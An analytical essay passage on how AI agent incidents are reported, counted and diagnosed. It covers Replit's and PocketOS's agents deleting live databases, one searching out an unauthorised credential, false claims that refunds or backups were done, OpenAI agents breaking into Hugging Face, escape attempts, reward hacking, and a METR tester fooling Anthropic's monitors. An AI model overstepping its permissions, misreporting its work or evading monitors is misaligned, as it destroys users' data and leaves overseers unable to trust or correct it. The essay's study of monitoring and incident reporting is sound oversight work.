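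The near doubling in July followed a low count in June, which works out at about five incidents a day, compared with 10.5 a day at the previous peak in March. The count returned almost to the March level in July, and the 30 days to 7 August set a record of 11.3 a day, about 8% above that peak. Most of the growth since October 2025 had therefore happened by March. The figures don't show why the count fell after March. By 9 August the observatory had identified 1,664 incidents. IT之家's headline gives this as the total for 2026, but it may include the cases from late 2025.

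### What a count of posts cannot show

The observatory counts incidents but not the runs in which nothing went wrong, so it can't calculate a rate. It also can't rank the developers, since the model with the most incidents may just be the one that people on X use most. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept these limits but argue that posts can still prove that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, give researchers ideas for experiments and reveal sudden changes that deserve investigation. The first claim is the strongest, because a few genuine cases are enough to prove that a behaviour occurs. A sudden change could come from a new model, a new fashion for posting or a popular new harness.

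Most of the incidents recorded in 2026 came from programmers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye. Few of them work for the companies that train the models. They use agents heavily and can read logs, and many of them are on X. As a result, the collection contains many reports of deleted files and few of problems in shops, hospitals or schools. Shaffer Shane and colleagues want to add other platforms, such as Reddit and GitHub. Reddit might broaden the sample somewhat, but GitHub would mostly add more programmers. The published results also don't separate business use from personal use.

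People can stage transcripts too, either by editing a screenshot or by telling the model beforehand how to behave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that nobody can doctor the shared-chat links that some posts contain, and that they give lower scores to posts that lack context or show signs of a joke. But only chat apps produce such links, and the evidence about agents, which cause most of the damage, consists largely of screenshots. The researchers compare their data with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Nobody can vouch for every Yellow Card report either, but together the reports are useful. When more certainty is needed, the researchers suggest contacting the people who posted.

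Someone must also notice an event, recognise it as important and publish it before it can be counted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, and developers' own records support this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Even if the count greatly understates how often models misbehave, it could still include many ordinary errors.

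It is especially hard to tell whether a model made an ordinary error or pursued a different goal, as with the refund message. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told Claude to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. They also advise caution about cases that rest on a model's written reasoning, since that reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer.

### Replit: the deployer answered

A public post can get a quick response, though not necessarily from the company that trained the model. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose product writes and runs software for its customers. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which bars any changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

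Lemkin described all this on X, with screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised there within days and announced that Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

In this case a customer complained to Replit, the deployer, which responded by changing its harness and permissions. Replit had built its agent on another company's model, and that company took no visible part. The changes made Replit's customers safer, but they could not stop the same model from ignoring a freeze or misreporting a backup in another company's product. Replit may have reported the case to the model's developer privately, as a large customer easily could.

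The case also shows how hard it is to count incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' software grouped five posts about Replit as one incident, which the team split into five on review. By the paper's own descriptions, two of the posts are about the same deleted database, two are about a later case in which Replit's agent wiped a codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of destructive acts by several companies' agents. The database deletion also took place three months before the study period. A few extra incidents barely affect a total of 698, but the team reviewed only groups of three or more posts. The paper calls this review manual, but according to its list of software, the team used Claude for it too.

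### PocketOS: the infrastructure company answered

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The next day the founder, Jer Crane, published his account of it on X as lifeof_jer, under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", apparently Cursor and Railway, the company that hosted the database.

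According to a reconstruction posted on Bubbles, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details failed to match. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, searched for a token (a kind of password for software) that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it also gave full authority to delete live data. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume as the data.

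Railway responded first. Crane's post reached 4.5 million views, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, joined the discussion and helped restore data within an hour. PocketOS still needed 30 hours to get its service running again. An article in the AI Incident Database (2026) calls the outcome a happy ending and credits Railway. It is unclear whether Anthropic replied to Crane or examined the case.

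Narrower tokens, a confirmation step and backups kept elsewhere would each have prevented or limited the loss, and none of them requires a change to the model. Anthropic would still want to know that its model, when it met an obstacle, searched for a credential it had not been given and used it to delete data. The written confession that Crane obtained is little help in finding out why, because a model asked to explain itself afterwards produces a plausible explanation that may not be the real cause.

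Better permissions could also have hidden the behaviour from the public. If the token had been limited to web addresses, the agent would still have searched for it and tried to use it, but the deletion would have failed. Crane would have had no outage to write about, and Anthropic would have been even less likely to hear that its model had attempted the deletion.

### Databases built on press reports

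Crane's case reached the main incident databases because journalists wrote about it. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone but relies heavily on news articles, lists it as Incident 1469, with three reports attached. The database appears to have added the entry within about a week, since *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives 1471 as the first incident number added from the beginning of May.

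The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and summarise news stories. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), an article in the AI Incident Database, says the agent decided by itself to delete the volume instead of stopping to ask a human. The first account describes a lack of skill, while the second is closer to misalignment. A developer would need the agent's full log to choose between them.

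The databases also cover much more than models that act against their users' wishes. The company Arcola AI used a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's contents into categories drawn up at MIT. According to MIT, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the reported incidents. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. In many of these cases, such as a scam with a cloned voice, the system did what its user wanted.

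The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds between May and July 2026, while the observatory recorded 306 in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found. They argue that journalists prefer stories with a death, a large loss or human drama, and that entries can take weeks or months to appear. The PocketOS entry appeared quickly because the incident involved a large loss and made a good headline.

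Different definitions of an incident make the totals even harder to compare. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) treats all of the more than 300 events the observatory counted in July as a single incident, because the OECD's monitor groups news articles by story. Someone who compared the two projects' totals without knowing this would badly underestimate how much the observatory had found.

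In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a research group that tests AI models, combines published cases with transcripts from its own evaluations. It grades each case by the level of oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent, so an agent that does no damage can still receive a high grade if its deception would have been hard to discover. This method suits near misses, which rarely make the news, but it can only cover those that somebody has documented.

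### Whether anyone would count the false refunds

The shop's twelve false refund messages would probably not appear in any of these collections. Newspapers are unlikely to report a late payment of €80, so the OECD's software would have no article to find. The engineer could submit the case to the AI Incident Database, but she has no more reason to do that than to write to the developer.

The observatory would find the case only if she posted a screenshot on X. That would make a customer's conversation public and tell the shop's other customers that its support agent makes false promises. A false refund message could qualify, since the observatory's collection includes a case in which Grok invented payment confirmations. But one screenshot of a polite chat looks much like an ordinary error, and Claude has instructions to treat it as one when in doubt. The refund tool's log would make the case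 stronger, but few people would think to include it in a post.

Larger businesses have stronger reasons not to publicise incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. For example, a bank's engineers might find that an agent sometimes reports checks it never made, and their evidence might be better than almost anything posted on X. They would fix the prompt, record the case in the bank's own system and perhaps tell their account manager, but posting it publicly would probably break their employment contracts.

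## Developers' own monitoring compared with reports from outside

Developers may need better monitoring more than better reporting forms. The evidence from 2026 supports this fairly well for agents that developers' own staff use, but much less well for customers' products. Developers have more conversations to study than any customer, and an AI model can now read them far faster than people could. If a developer could find a fault this way, it would matter less that a bank keeps its evidence of the same fault to itself.

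A monitor can check every conversation, including those that end with a satisfied customer. If a model told a customer "I've issued your refund" after the refund tool had rejected the request, a program that compares the two could flag the chat within minutes, without anyone having to fill in a form or risk embarrassing their employer.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its employees use. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) summarises the company's account of the system. GPT-5.4 Thinking receives the whole session, including the employee's requests, the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and the result of every tool call. It looks for actions that the employee did not intend or that break company rules. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigns a category and severity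 and alerts the safety and security teams to anything worrying.

The monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months. Roughly 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers. Many of these conversations came from staff who were deliberately provoking the agents. No conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for dangers such as coherent scheming.

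| How often OpenAI saw it | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Common (each under 1% of traffic) | Getting round restrictions, misreporting what the agent did, hiding doubts from the user |
| Uncommon | Asking for unnecessary confirmations, reward hacking |
| Rare but severe | Sending data to unapproved services, destructive actions such as deleting stored data |
| Very rare | Obeying instructions hidden in retrieved data, or planting instructions for a monitor or grader |
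| Never in real use | Deliberate underperformance, sabotage, scheming |

The false refund message would belong in the first row, because OpenAI's category of deception includes misreporting whether a task was finished. Even 1% of 20 million sessions would be 200,000, which is 200 times the number that went to reviewers, so most of the milder cases may never be seen by a person.

The monitoring led to at least one fix. In several cases, OpenAI's instructions to the agent had inadvertently encouraged it to work around obstacles. After OpenAI rewrote the instructions, the behaviour became less frequent but did not disappear. Because OpenAI noticed the fault, found a likely cause and made the change itself, it avoided the delays that a customer's report would face.

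OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with its employees' reports. The monitor flagged every case that staff had reported, as well as others that they would probably have missed. This is good evidence that a developer with full access needs few reports of obvious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about subtle misbehaviour. If staff had reported 30 cases and the monitor had caught them all, it could still plausibly be missing nearly 10% of similar cases, and the comparison can't reveal faults that neither staff nor the monitor would notice. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet say how often the monitor misses something in real traffic. The monitor performed perfectly in a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test unrealistically easy.

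A monitor might also overlook misbehaviour by a model much like itself. OpenAI checks each session several times with different models, including older ones, which should reduce this risk.

Monitoring employees is also easier than monitoring customers because a reviewer who sees an odd session can ask the colleague who started it what they wanted. The reviewer can't ask whoever started a chat with a clothes shop's refund agent, even if the contract lets the developer see the chat.

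### Learning from customers' chats without reading them

Anthropic's tool Clio, which the company described in December 2024, looks for patterns in users' chats while limiting what staff can see. Claude summarises each chat and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, Claude names the groups, and the system discards groups with too few users. Analysts then see the groups rather than the chats. Anthropic applied Clio to a million consumer chats. In a test on about 20,000 invented chats whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

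Discarding small groups protects privacy, but it also removes the groups in which a rare fault is easiest to see. Even if Clio covered the shop's chats, it might put twelve false refund messages in a large customer service group where most conversations had gone well. A monitor designed to detect false claims would be more likely to find them.

Anthropic has since used similar methods to look for specific harms. In January 2026 it published an analysis of 1.5 million consumer chats, searching for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in 1,000 chats were severe cases. Users tended to rate riskier chats more highly than others, so a developer that relied on complaints would have missed many of them.

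OpenAI tests new models on real ChatGPT conversations, a method it calls production evaluations. It removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the new model answer instead. A grader checks the answer for deception and other faults. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and real conversations give them fewer clues that they are being tested. Using this method, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched the web. OpenAI traced this to a training bug that rewarded superficial browser use.

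That fault resembles the false refund message, so production evaluations can find faults of this kind. But they work best when the developer can reproduce all of the model's input. To replay the refund chat with a new model, OpenAI would need the shop's refund tool, or a good imitation of it, to respond to whatever the new model did.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face learned of the same intrusion

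OpenAI's technical report on its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives the dates when each company learned what had happened.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's staff to one of the company's cybersecurity tests. They decided that the test could continue. |
| 5 July | A second alert revealed a serious breach inside OpenAI. The company shut down the affected system and resumed testing two days later. |
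| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, which is a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | A third alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, but it saw no link with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. The two companies established the link. |
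| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were involved. |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI knew that its own models were probably responsible. The case shows that an outsider can know about the damage before the developer does. But Hugging Face was reporting an intrusion it had suffered, not a fault in a product it had bought, so the case doesn't show how well a customer's complaint would have worked.

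OpenAI might eventually have found the intrusion through its own alerts, but the two companies had to compare evidence to connect it with Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation.

The earlier alerts are a more serious problem for the view that developers can rely on monitoring, because they came before the break-in and OpenAI failed to triage them properly. A team at the company had also seen agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that the leaders responsible had not grasped their significance in early July.

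OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had focused on employees' coding agents rather than on research and testing. The company has since extended it, and estimates that the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate with the benefit of knowing what the warning signs looked like. It wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

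The outside discovery also prompted OpenAI to review millions of its own past runs, which revealed problems that no customer or victim could have found. Cheating on tasks had become more frequent during the training runs that contributed to the incident, and in some cases the reward signal had reinforced it.

The report gives another reason not to judge customers' products by how models behave inside the developer. In a new test, OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt instead of a basic research set-up. If these can make that much difference, a fault that never appears in the developer's own products may still be common in a deployer's.

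### What searches, testers and strangers found

Anthropic found similar incidents by searching its own records. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth incident, from January. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. Preparing for outside scrutiny thus helped the company find evidence it had held for about seven months.

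Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because an error had left the tests connected to the internet and Claude had written that it thought everything was simulated. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A developer that investigates itself has an interest in which explanation is right. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of the company, including a letter to Congress that gave the earlier explanation, which Anthropic later walked back.

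Outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found another case when they tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The safeguards that normally restrict hacking were switched off, so that rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

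A developer may also know about an incident without telling anyone. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had stayed quiet for weeks.

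Researchers then traced the agents to other sites. According to Fortune (2026), the agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and their activity on a university web page exposed someone's access key in a public log. Neither the teacher nor the university had an obvious reason to suspect OpenAI. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026), which suggests that its own employees also needed a better way to report problems.

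None of these cases began with a report from a business customer. Customers' reports have had a clearer effect on ordinary quality problems, including some that developers' own tests had missed.

### What METR thought of Anthropic's monitoring

In early 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing its monitors by acting in place of an AI model trying to avoid detection. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have exposed the plan almost immediately. METR therefore concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

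That conclusion depends on the model's written reasoning revealing the misbehaviour, which does not always happen. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents that occurred in its own tests. Monitors that review reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. They caught the other incidents, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

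METR returned to the subject in October, reviewing the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that low risk was the best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

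METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

The report's detailed account of monitoring covers use inside Anthropic, where the company considers a catastrophe more likely than in customers' products. This priority is reasonable if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, but it means that neither the report nor METR's review provides much evidence about whether Anthropic would notice a shop's false refund messages.

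### Why an accurate monitor can still swamp its reviewers

According to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating in September come from both real use and internal tests, some of which were designed to provoke misbehaviour. The episodes include successful and failed attempts to get round safeguards. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

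Part of the explanation is that developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour can create a great deal of work. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 escape attempts.

Monitoring customers' products would create a different problem, because most alerts about a rare fault would be false. In the earlier example, a false claim occurs 100 times in 10 million runs a month. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the other runs.

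| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of a completed action | 100 | 90 |
| No such fault | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. If each alert took ten minutes to review, this single type of fault would occupy about ten full-time reviewers. Improving the monitor to catch all 100 real cases would hardly change the workload. Reducing the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would cut the number of alerts to about 1,090, but only one in twelve would be real.

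Anthropic's wider search for incidents began with roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents, but nothing else as serious. At five minutes per transcript, people would have needed more than 400 years of full-time work to review the 9.2 million. Using a model for the review makes a search of this size possible, though the reviewing model can be misled too.

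Reviewers often need to know what the business wanted the model to do. An agent that deletes 4,000 files may be clearing out a test folder on request or destroying customers' records, and the log can look much the same in both cases. The business that runs the agent can tell the difference almost immediately. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target in its exercise. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was permitted. Anyone who knew the purpose of the exercise could have corrected this at once.

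The clothes shop can settle the refund case by checking its ledger. Suppose every deployer in the example had an equivalent record. A completed action would be missing from the record in all 90 real cases and, because of slow bookkeeping, in 50 of the 10,000 false alarms. If reviewers looked only at those 140 alerts, 64% would be real, compared with less than 1% before.

A complaint without such a record is less decisive. If one in 100 complaints that "your model lied" describes a real fault, a flag from the same monitor raises the probability of a real fault to about 90%, but only if the monitor flags harmless chats no more often when a customer has complained. It may well flag them more often, because a chat that annoys a customer may also be more likely to trigger the monitor. If the monitor wrongly flags one in ten harmless chats that drew complaints, the probability rises to only about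 8%.

The ledger is more useful because it does not depend on how the conversation reads. If a developer is allowed to see the chats, it could ask its customers to check flagged ones against their own records. If not, the shop could run the monitor itself, check the alerts against its ledger and send the developer only the cases it confirms.

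## Post-mortems: telling a faulty model from a faulty product

Even if the clothes shop checks its twelve false refund messages against the ledger and sends them to the developer, someone still has to work out whether the model, the harness, the servers or the shop's own software caused them. Developers rarely publish how they work this out. Anthropic has done so twice, in September 2025 and April 2026, after customers complained that its Claude models had got worse. Both times it concluded that the models were sound and something around them had gone wrong.

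### September 2025: three faults in the servers

By late August 2025, programmers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of poor answers from Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the models or had quietly changed them.

Three overlapping server faults caused Claude's performance issues, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). Another, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, put odd characters or broken code into some answers.

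The third fault affected how the model chose its words. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then keeps only the few most likely to choose from. A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, interfered with this selection. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The first fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August, but a far smaller share at most other times. *Anthropic status*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), quotes a notice that dates the fault from 5 August to 4 September and describes the share of requests affected only as "a small percentage". The second fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.

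Customers could therefore give conflicting reports that were all accurate. One might have had four bad days with Opus, another a bad month with Sonnet, and a third no trouble. A customer who repeated a failed request might have reached a healthy server and got a good answer, which would have made the first failure look like bad luck.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the test. Rare faults also barely change an average score. Suppose a fault affects 1% of requests and turns half of those from a pass into a fail. The score on a 500-task test would fall by half a percentage point, but if the model normally passes 70% of the tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by about two points.

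Anthropic's privacy controls then made the complaints hard to investigate, because they limit when engineers can open customers' conversations, especially those that nobody has submitted as feedback. If a programmer complained on Reddit that Claude had broken her code, Anthropic's engineers could not simply look up the conversation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic identified the faults only after many such complaints.

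The company promised more sensitive evaluations, and tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing privacy. Mike Hearn, a programmer, objected on Hacker News that the company seemed to lack basic automated tests for the compiler bug and was just relying more on evaluations. Seven months later, its evaluations missed another set of faults.

### April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the second wave of complaints to three changes in its coding tool. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a kit that other businesses use to build agents. They did not affect customers whose own software called the same models directly through Anthropic's API, so two businesses using the same model could have had quite different experiences.

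| Change | Introduced | First complaints | Fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | Soon afterwards; Anthropic began investigating in early March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March | No separate date published | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 April | No separate date published | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

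The first change was deliberate. The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons about a task, and some customers had complained that at high effort it thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In response, Anthropic found in tests that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent, and made it the default. Other customers then complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic tried making the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, so it eventually reversed the change.

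The second change was meant to save time when a customer resumed a session after more than an hour. By then Anthropic's temporary copy of the conversation had expired, and processing everything again would be slow and costly, so the company decided to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the session resumed. A bug deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so it forgot things, repeated itself and picked odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made customers use up their allowances faster, and someone could easily have treated reports of that as billing complaints.

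The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

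Neither evaluations nor employees' own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Many employees were using a version built for testing new features instead of the one customers had. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it, even when staff tested the public version. It had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

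The company credits customers with making the diagnosis possible. Some had used Claude Code's /feedback command, and others had posted specific, reproducible examples online. The company does not distinguish businesses from individual subscribers or say how many reports it received.

The post-mortem appeared on 23 April, about seven weeks after the first change. Rajesh Jethwa, a software consultant, pointed out the delay in LeadDev. Before the post-mortem appeared, some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response, according to Fortune (2026).

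### The complaint from AMD

One business's complaint is public in unusual detail. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed it on 2 April on Claude Code's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. AMD's engineers were using Claude Code in their work, and she wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering".

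InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the complaint drew on 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of Claude's reasoning. Claude itself wrote the analysis, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. The analysis found that Claude had begun to edit code before studying it properly. The average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, which cites The Register.

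AMD's team also had a script that caught Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. The script caught nothing before 8 March, then about ten cases a day until the end of the month.

The team could make these comparisons only because it had kept old logs. In *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the complaint, a commenter who claimed to have written the report said that Claude Code deletes its local logs after 20 days by default. Most customers who thought Claude had been better in January therefore had only their memories as evidence.

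Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on 6 April, arguing that the team had misread part of the data. He said Claude Code had stopped showing the model's reasoning, so the stored transcripts also lacked it, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped reasoning. He acknowledged that the model had set the length of its own reasoning since 9 February, and that the default effort had been medium since early March. He advised customers who wanted more reasoning to raise the effort setting.

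Cherny's reply did not mention the bug that was deleting Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic fixed four days later. The post-mortem supports some of AMD's claims but not others.

| Claim | What the post-mortem supports |
|---|---|
| Claude Code had got worse | Yes |
| The decline began in February | No; the earliest cause it gives dates from 4 March |
| Claude was reasoning less | Partly; the default effort fell, and a bug later discarded reasoning that Claude had already done |
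| The decline was linked to the hiding of Claude's reasoning | No; it does not list this as a cause, and Cherny denied it |
| The fault lay outside the model | Yes, in the product |
| Anthropic reduced reasoning when its servers were busy | No; Anthropic denies ever degrading its models intentionally |

The three causes seem to match AMD's symptoms less closely than InfoQ concludes. Anthropic introduced the limit on length two weeks after the complaint. The commenter who claimed to have written the report had set effort to the maximum, so the lower default should not have affected that person. The reasoning bug began 18 days after the script started catching problems, and the change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. If the commenter described the team's settings correctly, none of the three changes explains why AMD's trouble began when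 it did.

Something else may have changed at Anthropic, or part of the cause may have been at AMD. One commenter on Hacker News suggested that the team's agents had produced so much code that even a good model would struggle with it. Another noticed that the 117% rise in corrections for dodging responsibility was a rise from 6 cases to 13 in more than 18,000 prompts. If the two periods were equally busy, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. The fall in code reading is harder to dismiss as chance, since it is an average over a very large number of tool calls.

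Other evidence in the Hacker News discussion conflicts. An independent tracker of Claude Code's performance showed no problem, but if it starts a new session for each test, it could not have triggered a bug that appears only after an hour's pause. Several programmers had seen no decline, and some thought this was because they split their work into small steps. One who used the same model through a different coding tool had noticed no change, although colleagues using Claude Code were complaining. That comparison suggested that the problem was in the harness, where Anthropic later found the faults.

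But others reported similar trouble with Opus 4.6 in products that did not use Claude Code, and one of them, who worked at Amazon, had gone back to Opus 4.5. The causes given in the post-mortem can't explain these complaints, which may have come from differences between the two models. If so, some customers who blamed a secret change were describing how the model had behaved since its release.

AMD was also better placed to get an answer than most customers, and a clothes shop with equally good logs might have waited much longer. Laurenzo's complaint received more than 2,200 reactions, press coverage and, within four days, a reply from the head of the product. In July, Cherny appeared on AMD's podcast with the company's chief technology officer, according to AMD's *‘Advanced Insights’: Agentic AI and the Future of Software Development* (2026).

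### What makes a report usable

A report is most useful when it helps the developer rule out causes. The two investigations suggest five details that do this. Most reporting forms omit two of them, the model's version and the access route.

| Detail | Why it mattered | What the clothes shop could write |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The server faults affected different models on different dates, and the April fixes came in numbered releases of Claude Code | The model's full name, and the date the shop last changed its own prompt |
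| Access route | The April changes did not affect the API | The name of the cloud service and of any ready-made harness |
| Full transcript | The reasoning bug appeared only after an hour's pause, which nobody could see without timestamps | The system prompt, every message, every tool call and its result, with times |
| Rate of occurrence | A single bad answer could be ordinary variation | 12 false messages in 600 refund requests in March |
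| Comparison with an earlier date | AMD's old logs turned an impression into a measured change | No false messages in 580 refund requests in January |

The comparison is often the hardest detail to supply. One commenter on Hacker News, a data scientist, had software assess 118 of their conversations with Claude since 6 March and found signs of frustration in 43%. Without a figure for February, that rate can't show a decline.

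The shop's invented numbers are much more informative. If the fault had already occurred in 2% of requests in January, the chance of seeing none in 580 would be less than one in 100,000. So something changed between January and March, provided the shop counted the same way both times. The shop may have caused the change itself, for example by rewriting its prompt in February, so a record of its own changes is as important as a record of the model's.

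The engineer could also test the access route directly. If the shop had built its agent on Anthropic's Agent SDK, this would mean sending the same conversations to the same model through the API. If the fault did not recur over enough repetitions, it would probably lie in the harness.

People who use a model interactively are better able to notice a decline than businesses that run it unattended. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in automated work, a drop in quality can stay hidden until "3 tasks downstream". By then the business may have the final result but not the intermediate steps a developer would need.

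### Deliberate limits that look like faults

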